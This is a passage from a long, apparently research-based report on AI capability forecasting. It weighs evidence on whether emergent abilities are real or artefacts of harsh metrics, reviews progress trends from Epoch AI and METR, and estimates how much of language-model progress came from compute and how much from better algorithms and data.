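The last column, calculated from the compute figures that Wei and colleagues list, is a reason for caution. The graphs include no model between the two sizes in each row, so a score that rose gradually across a 43-fold gap would look the same as one that jumped suddenly within it.

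Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, give the scaling claim better support. When given one example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective caused the failure, and suggested training a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM then beat guessing without that redesign, by scaling to 540 billion parameters and eight times GPT-3's compute.

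But the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than guessing, while two larger models trained with more compute, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, did not. They suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Fine-tuning a model to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon made it work at 11 billion. Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, and found no clear pattern in which types of task were emergent. Arithmetic, the original example, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

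### How a harsh metric creates a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability that it gets a token right is

p = e<sup>−loss</sup>,

which also rises smoothly. If the scorer gives credit only when all L tokens are right, and errors are independent, the score is

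accuracy ≈ p<sup>L</sup>.

For an answer ten tokens long, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three errors from the average answer but adds only 11 points to the score, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 55 points. Small tests exaggerate the effect because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions and appear unable to do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors in real answers are not independent, but they found that the formula reproduced the general shape of the published graphs.

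"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It used four versions of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the whole answer had to be right, scores on long answers jumped as the models got larger. Scores on the same outputs improved smoothly when they were based on how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance when the whole answer had to be right.

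BIG-Bench gave similar results. The emergent abilities that Wei listed appeared on only four of its 39 preferred metrics, and two of those metrics accounted for more than 92% of the abilities. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave full credit if the model put the highest probability on the right option and none otherwise. When the team rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

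Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But the number of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single images, but appeared to gain a sudden ability when the researchers gave credit only for getting every image in a group right. These experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump, but not that every jump in a language model has that cause. The researchers said explicitly that they were not claiming large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

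They could not rerun the tests on PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, because outsiders had no access to those models. Even for GPT-3 they had only four sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. A smooth line through so few points doesn't rule out a sudden change between the two largest.

### What smooth scores leave unexplained

Wei and colleagues had considered part of this explanation a year earlier. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they plotted loss as well as accuracy and found that loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was no better than chance. On three tasks with written answers, they tried metrics that give partial credit, but the jumps remained. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed by simulation that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, also change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly.

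*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides a better test. The researchers compared models' pre-training loss with their results on MMLU and C-Eval, another set of exam questions, at many points during training. They measured accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a threshold, so using a smooth metric did not remove the turning point. The change is better described as a bend than a leap, since performance started to improve at the threshold but did not reach its final level there.

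A smooth measure can also hide a qualitative difference. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes how GPT-3 models of different sizes responded when asked for the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models put almost no probability on the right answers. Larger ones named a president, but mostly answered "George Washington" both times. Only still larger models got both right. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as model size increased.

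People often need the whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit can go to the wrong account. If a model's accuracy on such a task rises from 11% to 90%, its users gain something they did not have before, even if the token probabilities improved smoothly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point about general capabilities, for which the all-or-nothing metric is often the one that matters. It also warns that researchers may be choosing smooth metrics in hindsight, after they have seen the ability appear. It is much easier to draw a smooth curve through GPT-3's arithmetic results in 2023 than to predict in 2019 which model would first be able to add.

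### Jumps that depend on chance

Laboratories usually train only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

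Accuracy jumped at a particular size with some seeds and rose steadily with others, although the data and settings were identical. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly had not. Someone who trains only one model at each size sees a jump whenever one model comes from the failing group and the next from the successful group.

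The share of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size, but there was also a real threshold. Models with fewer than three layers never learned the general method, and successful ones appeared abruptly at three. At the smallest sizes where any model succeeded, most still failed, so a graph based on one run per size would have put the minimum size too high.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had created the two groups by replacing exact-match accuracy with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes smoothly. The groups remained. This contradicts the strongest reading of Schaeffer's argument, that better metrics will always turn a jump into a smooth curve. It is also evidence against the idea that an ability appears at one fixed model size.

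The team found something similar in real language models. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most of the models scored close to zero because they couldn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, they split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored roughly as well as guessing or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached that level with only 10%.

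Most of that split concerns whether the model learned to give a valid answer, not whether it knew the subject. The models were also small, and most of each network kept its original training, so nobody can infer how much luck affects a frontier model. But the experiments do weaken the common inference that if one model lacks an ability, others of the same size will lack it too.

A model can gain individual skills suddenly even when its loss falls smoothly, as scaling laws describe. If it learned 1,000 skills at 1,000 different moments, each would change its average loss by very little, and the total would look smooth. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses a theory of this kind. It also reports that altering a handful of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use, can bring out an ability earlier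 than it would otherwise appear. So at least some of these abilities depend on a small, identifiable part of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which of the others reflect a real change in the model's mechanism.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

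One way to forecast an ability while models still fail at the task is to let a model attempt each problem many times. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts should produce about ten successes, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. Researchers can then measure that rate across several model sizes and extend the trend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that this method needs a success rate above zero. It is therefore least useful for the most distant abilities, which matter most to a forecast of general intelligence.

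Another approach is to fine-tune small models on the task. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that this can make an ability appear at a smaller scale than usual. Zhao and colleagues take the result to mean that small models may have enough capacity for the task but see too few examples of it in ordinary training data. If so, fine-tuning experiments could show in advance what the next model will be able to do without fine-tuning. They could also show that a supposed limit of scale was a shortage of suitable data, which costs less to fix than building a model ten times larger.

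A third method uses loss thresholds. Developers can use a scaling law to predict the loss of a somewhat larger model. If they also knew the loss at which an ability appears, they could estimate the compute needed to reach it. But researchers found the thresholds for MMLU and C-Eval by observing models cross them, so they can't find a threshold this way for an ability that no model has yet shown.

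Forecasts have sometimes been too low. Experts predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, but Hoffmann and colleagues noted that Chinchilla had already beaten that in March 2022. This is one result on one test, but it fits what harsh metrics would produce, since a forecaster who extends the flat part of such a curve will predict too low a score.

New methods for using a model can also bring out unexpected abilities. Asking a model to write out its reasoning helped LaMDA with mathematics problems only once training compute had reached about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A test of GPT-3 in 2020 that did not ask for reasoning would have missed abilities that people later found in models of that size. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that such methods could produce larger jumps than the usual graphs show. An ability can appear this way without an increase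 in model size, even if the method would not have helped a much smaller model.

### Krakauer's objection to the word

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that language-model research misuses the word "emergence", which physicists and biologists used long before AI researchers did. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys about 100 papers, and according to Krakauer and colleagues, most of them equate emergence with abilities that appear abruptly as models or datasets grow. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system's parts have organised themselves in a way that allows a new and simpler description, whether or not the change was sudden. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and bulk motion, without following each molecule.

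A jump in a test score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that doesn't work until someone writes its last control loop. Its performance then jumps from nothing to perfect, but nobody would call the result emergent. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find a compact representation inside it that the model uses to solve the task. One candidate is the internal map of the board that a small transformer seemed to form when trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. But another team found that the map might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer's team thought there was only weak evidence that the model relied on it.

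They also distinguish capability from intelligence, which in their view means solving many problems with a few ideas that carry over between fields, or doing "more with less". A calculator is highly capable but not intelligent in this sense. They saw little reason to expect such intelligence from models trained to do well on benchmarks.

This matters little for predicting when a model will pass a particular exam, but a great deal for the second part of the scaling claim, that the jumps add up to general intelligence. A model that has learned a general rule should handle problems unlike those in its training, while one with thousands of special rules may need more data for each new kind of problem. Either could produce a sudden rise in MMLU scores. If Gwern's argument is right, lower loss will favour the general rule, so evidence from inside networks would test the argument more directly than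 another graph of scores. OpenAI's report that Astra has helped solve open mathematics problems shows that models can now do more than repeat known solutions. Krakauer's team could still call that capability rather than intelligence until someone shows how the model did it.

### Overall progress since 2023

If scale regularly produced large leaps in general ability, they should appear in measures that cover many tasks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one number. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

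Astra reached 167 on the index in September 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is a gain of 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year, which is very close to the existing trend. OpenAI's largest training run brought a big improvement but no visible break in the index. Because the index averages many benchmarks, it would hide a jump in any single one, so this result is evidence only against a sudden jump across many abilities at once.

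METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction two months later reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), for example, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

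Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is about two doublings from GPT-5 six months earlier, as the recent trend would predict. METR next gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but this result doesn't show whether the trend continued. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Beyond that point, a sudden improvement or a slowdown would be hard to tell from steady growth.

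Steady growth in the horizon can still make a particular job possible quickly. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of work. With a horizon of 4 hours, it would finish a 16-hour job about 6% of the time, because it would have to get through four 4-hour stretches in a row, each with a 50% chance of success. If the horizon doubled every four months, its success rate on that job would be 50% after eight months and 84% after sixteen. An employer might see a useless system become useful within those sixteen months, even though METR's graph showed the same steady growth as before.

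Neither Epoch's nor METR's record isolates the effect of scale, because both plot results against dates, whereas Wei's graphs use training compute. Progress per year can speed up because companies spend more on compute each year, their methods improve faster, or both, even if no model makes a larger gain per unit of compute. The faster growth in Epoch's index began at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning, so a change of method is a plausible cause, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. OpenAI's o3, whose score on Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 puzzles surprised many people, also came from that new kind of training.

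### What a forecaster can infer

The evidence supports qualitative jumps in what people can use a model for, since a small reduction in errors can turn a task that almost always fails into one that usually works. There is also good evidence, mostly from small models, that networks sometimes learn a single skill abruptly. Epoch's index shows no sign of a leap in general ability from one generation of models to the next.

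So a forecaster should give little weight to a task just because today's models fail at it. Word in Context shows that a failure doesn't always call for a new idea. A success rate that is low but rising with scale is better evidence that more scale will help. If the rate stays at zero after thousands of attempts and after fine-tuning, the case for a missing idea is stronger, though not conclusive. Some abilities appeared unexpectedly, but that doesn't mean all the others will. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which no model of the time did better than guessing, and warned that some abilities might never emerge or might stop improving before they were good enough to use.

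In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer concluded from his results that if general intelligence arrives, "we should be able to see it coming". The definition of general intelligence makes this harder. A machine that must do nearly all intellectual work faces a metric as harsh as the ten-token answer, because it can fail by lacking a few important abilities. Asking only whether AGI has arrived would therefore reveal no progress until it had. Forecasters would need to track the separate abilities, including those still close to zero, with tests hard enough to keep measuring progress. METR's 16-hour limit shows that such tests can fall behind the models they measure.

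## Whether past progress came from compute or from better methods

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for compute comes from the history of AI before large language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claimed that over 70 years the most effective methods had been general ones that could use more and more computation. Researchers usually worked as if their computers would never get faster, so they built in what people already knew about the problem. That helped at first, but then it stopped helping, and methods based on search or learning eventually overtook theirs because computation had become much cheaper.

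He gave four main cases. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer-vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but modern vision networks learn nearly everything from examples and keep little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image.

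A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI still depended heavily on human design. His first example was convolution, which people designed so that a network would recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture. A network that had to learn this from scratch would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also chose the rest of the architecture and the training procedure, and collected and labelled the training pictures. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI had succeeded without human knowledge when the human work had only moved elsewhere.

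Brooks also objected that networks could need billions of examples where a person might need a handful, and that only very large companies could pay for the computation. He thought progress could not continue on that basis. Developers have since proved him wrong by spending much more and getting much further, though as he expected, only very large companies can afford to do this.

The two men disagree partly about what counts as evidence for each side. Convolution is a human idea that lets a network benefit from more computation, so each can cite it in his favor. Sutton accepted that methods matter, since somebody had to invent search, self-play and statistical learning. His claim was about which inventions last. We can't work out from four success stories how much of each improvement came from faster computers and how much from the new method. To do that, researchers need to measure both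 in the same units.

### Measuring a better method in units of compute

The usual measure of a better method is its *compute-equivalent gain*. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f, the gain is f. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by this gain.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this gain for the whole field. They collected results on three standard sets of text and had enough information to use 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023. They then took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N and training tokens D with effective values that grow every year:

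N<sub>eff</sub> = N × e<sup>g(Y − Y₀)</sup>

D<sub>eff</sub> = D × e<sup>h(Y − Y₀)</sup>

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement that best fit the data. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h even if physical compute stays the same. The paper's preferred fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

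Ho's team extended this kind of trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimated that better methods had helped as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have. Later work often gives the period for this figure as 2012 to 2023. The team called the extrapolation naive and said they hadn't directly observed a gain that large in their data. The figure also depends heavily on the halving time. Over nine years, halving every 7.5 months gives about 22,000, halving every 8.4 months gives about 7,400, and the two ends of the confidence interval give about 190 and 17 million.

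Raw compute grew roughly a million-fold in the same nine years. Multiplying that by the 22,000-fold gain from better methods gives a roughly 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Raw compute accounts for 6 of the 10.3 powers of ten in that increase, or 58%.

Ho and colleagues also divided the reduction in prediction error among the factors behind it, using a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. By this measure, bigger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, for instance, they accounted for about 93%, and better methods for 7%. The transformer gave a gain of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress in methods.

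Developers usually adopted better methods and bigger computers at the same time, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Statistical analysis can separate them only if some models had one without the other, and few did. Experimenters can create such models by training old and new designs side by side.

### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed.

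Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave a gain of 1.17, a better way of marking each token's position gave 1.44, and changing where the network rescales its internal values gave 1.87. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67. The choice among common learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

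The team also compared their modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network most language researchers used before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. The modern transformer had a gain of 7.9 over the LSTM, but multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in the Model T, so the test would make the new engine look better than it is.

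They then added other researchers' estimates for three things they had not tested: better training data, better ways to divide text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. That brought the total to about 76, or about 1/290 of 22,000.

The likely explanation is that some improvements are worth more at larger scale. Gundlach's team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted a power law to the loss of each. They first subtracted 1.9, their estimate of an ideal predictor's loss:

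- transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C<sup>−0.093</sup>
- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C<sup>−0.067</sup>

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the ideal loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Setting the two loss formulas equal shows that this ratio grows as C<sup>0.28</sup>, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. This is a *scale-dependent improvement*. If the formulas' exponents had been equal, the gain would have been the same at every scale. That was nearly the case when the team reversed four changes that researchers had made to the transformer since 2017, which moved the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089.

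The second scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's balance between model size and data to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula is correct and that earlier developers had followed Kaplan's advice, although nobody knows what balance many of them used.

Finally, they estimated the gains from all the changes at a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Because gains multiply, the shares in the last column use logarithms.

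| Change | Estimated gain in 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this total. But nobody has measured any of the gains in the table at the 2023 budget, which is more than 10,000 times larger than any run in the experiments. The measured gaps are the 7.9 and the 29. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the two changes still accounted for most of it.

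The LSTM line could also be wrong. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The reconstruction also still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data might explain part of the shortfall, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on data.

If the widening gap is real, the contributions of compute and methods are harder to separate. If a company had adopted the transformer in 2017 and never improved its methods again, but bought more chips every year, its methods would still seem to improve each year when measured against an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models of increasing size. The gain from the models' methods grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary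 transformers.

This matters for forecasts that multiply growth in compute by progress in methods as if they were independent. If compute stopped growing, some of the measured progress in methods would also stop. It also means small laboratories gained less. With 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, all the improvements together may give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

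Improvements that depend on scale are also hard to recognise early. A researcher with little compute might test a method that would be very valuable at scale, see a modest gain and abandon it. Khatri's team had a similar problem with reinforcement learning.

### Comparing 809 language models

Ho's data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at more recent models and at exam questions. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Then they fitted this regression, where y is a model's score after a correction for guessing:

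ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log<sub>10</sub>C + period + developer + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. The period term is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it represents progress that developers share. The developer term, the "secret sauce" of the title, is whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others trained with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

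An effect in log-odds can be converted to a compute-equivalent gain by dividing it by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result. Models in the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models in the first with the same compute, so the shared progress over roughly a year and a half was equivalent to using about 7.5 times as much compute (10<sup>0.692/0.789</sup>). Some differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek's models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and Microsoft's about 60 times. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

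Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores. It mattered much more at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2%. The best in the last was GPT-4.5, with 84.6% and an estimated 5,000 times more training compute. The rise from one score to the other is 2.5 in log-odds, which Mertens and colleagues broke down as follows:

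| Source of the change | Calculation | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 0.789 × log<sub>10</sub>(5,000) = 0.789 × 3.7 | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | 0.789 × log<sub>10</sub>(7.5) = 0.789 × 0.88 | +0.7 |
| Developer | OpenAI's effect minus Meta's | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | whatever is left over | −1.3 |

The extra compute alone would have been more than enough to produce the change in score between the top models. A related calculation attributes 77% of Llama 2's total score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. From results like these, Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute is responsible for 80 to 90% of frontier performance.

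Models trained with less compute improved in a different way. Major developers needed 50 times less compute in the last period than in the first to score about 15%. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to that reduction. Whether progress came from compute or better methods therefore depends on whether we are asking how the best model improved or why an ordinary model now needs less compute.

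### How far to trust the compute share

The 5,000-fold figure is the least reliable number in the calculation. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which they acknowledged was very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. If the estimate is ten times too high, compute contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the leftover shrinks from −1.3 to −0.5. An overestimate would produce this pattern of a large contribution from compute, partly cancelled by an unexplained loss.

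Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that source. The best late model in this version is DeepSeek V3, which used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2. Compute adds 1.5 and shared progress adds 0.7, so compute's contribution is about twice as large as that of shared progress, instead of four times. The terms in this version don't add up to the printed total, so this version is only a rough check.

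The slope is also uncertain. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times more compute added only 0.467 to the log-odds, compared with 0.789 in the full sample. If we use that group's coefficients to compare Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, compute contributes 1.7, shared progress 0.8 and the difference between the companies 0.7, which would put compute only slightly ahead of methods. This doesn't overturn the main result, because the sample is small and errors in the compute estimates would make the slope look flatter than it is, but it is a reason not to treat the 80 to 90% figure as precise.

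The shared progress is also uncertain. The whole gain appears between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Among major developers alone, the gain is smaller and not statistically significant. Some of it could be due to a change in which small developers posted their models, or in how well they trained them.

The largest omission is reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute such models use while answering. Adding them lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though scale was still the biggest factor. The omission matters more for recent progress. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more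 compute for reinforcement learning.

Progress from reinforcement learning could count as compute or as method, because it uses a lot of compute, but developers had little reason to use that much before they had a method that worked. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 estimate, puts the gain from early reasoning models at about 10 on tests of science and mathematics. This method may therefore have been worth more than all the shared progress in Mertens's data, although it also made answers more expensive.

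The result also comes mainly from one exam. On a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and compute's share at the frontier was slightly lower, at 73% instead of 75%. Results could differ more for other abilities, especially long tasks such as programming projects, which neither test covers.

Even with perfect data, the start date would limit what we can learn from the regression. Language-model developers had moved to transformers well before October 2022. The slope of 0.789 therefore measures the effect of adding compute to transformers, and part of what it attributes to compute is the transformer's advantage at large scale. If Gundlach's extrapolation is roughly right, someone who had spent the same money on LSTMs would have got much less for it. Sutton could cite the 5,000-fold increase in compute as support for his view, but Brooks could reply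 that the transformer, a human invention, made that compute worth buying.

### Why estimates of yearly progress range so widely

The most important number for forecasts is the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. The gap compounds, so after five years a yearly factor of 2 reduces the compute needed 32 times, while a yearly factor of 10 reduces it 100,000 times.

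The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one capability scale and estimates how quickly capability rises after allowing for compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on hard science questions with open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025.

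| Source | Reduction in compute per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6 times | Small training experiments |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | Text prediction by 231 models |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) | Cost of running a model, not training it |
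| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 9 times (3 to 40) | Many tests, models with the best methods only |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (2 to 50) | Ho's personal best guess, including post-training |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of three- or fourfold algorithmic progress per year match by coincidence, because two are about training models and the third is about running them. The cost of running models may have fallen mostly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one.

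Distillation can also distort estimates of training efficiency, because researchers normally count only the compute that went into the small model, not what its teacher used. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This apparent gain in efficiency of more than 30-fold required training the teacher first. Distillation is therefore real progress for anyone who wants a cheap model, but it helps much less in building the first model with a new ability.

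Estimates based on only a few models can also be unreliable. One way to estimate how fast methods improve is to pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about five times less compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million, in a year. Estimates that use more models avoid such absurd results but need stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 formula, for example, treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time. He now accepts the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that this is false and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

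Better data is another reason, and many estimates count it as better algorithms. Patel and Han separated the two by training models with different combinations of each year's methods and datasets, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The product of these is 44, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This shortfall resembles the overlap in Gundlach's ablations.

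Patel and Han warned against concluding that model research mattered little. Much of it went into making very large runs possible, by stopping the numbers inside the network from growing out of control or by fitting the model into memory. Training at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP doesn't require those inventions, so an experiment at that scale shows no benefit from them. They also expected careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text as well.

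The low estimates in the table come from small experiments, and the high ones from comparisons of frontier models. The high estimates therefore include scale-dependent gains, better data and some post-training. This makes them closer to what a leading company has experienced, but less useful for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing, because some of the gains they measure depended on that growth.

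### Who would have found the methods anyway

None of these estimates shows how much publication contributed. Mertens and colleagues use "shared progress" to mean the average improvement across developers, which would look the same whether developers had read the same papers, hired each other's staff, trained on each other's outputs or made the same discoveries separately. The developer effects are just as hard to interpret, since a company may do well because of a secret method, better data or more careful engineering.

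Openness could therefore have had a large effect even if compute accounts for a large share of past progress. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every developer in Mertens's data could build on it. If Google had kept it secret, other laboratories might have invented something similar within a year, or they might have spent the next decade scaling LSTMs. We can use Gundlach's figures to estimate how much extra compute those laboratories would have needed during the delay, but not how long it would have lasted.

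## How open sharing can speed research, and how it can slow it

Once DeepMind had published the Chinchilla formula, other developers could use it without repeating hundreds of training runs, and outsiders could find and correct its errors. Finding and correcting them would have been easier if DeepMind had also released the underlying data.

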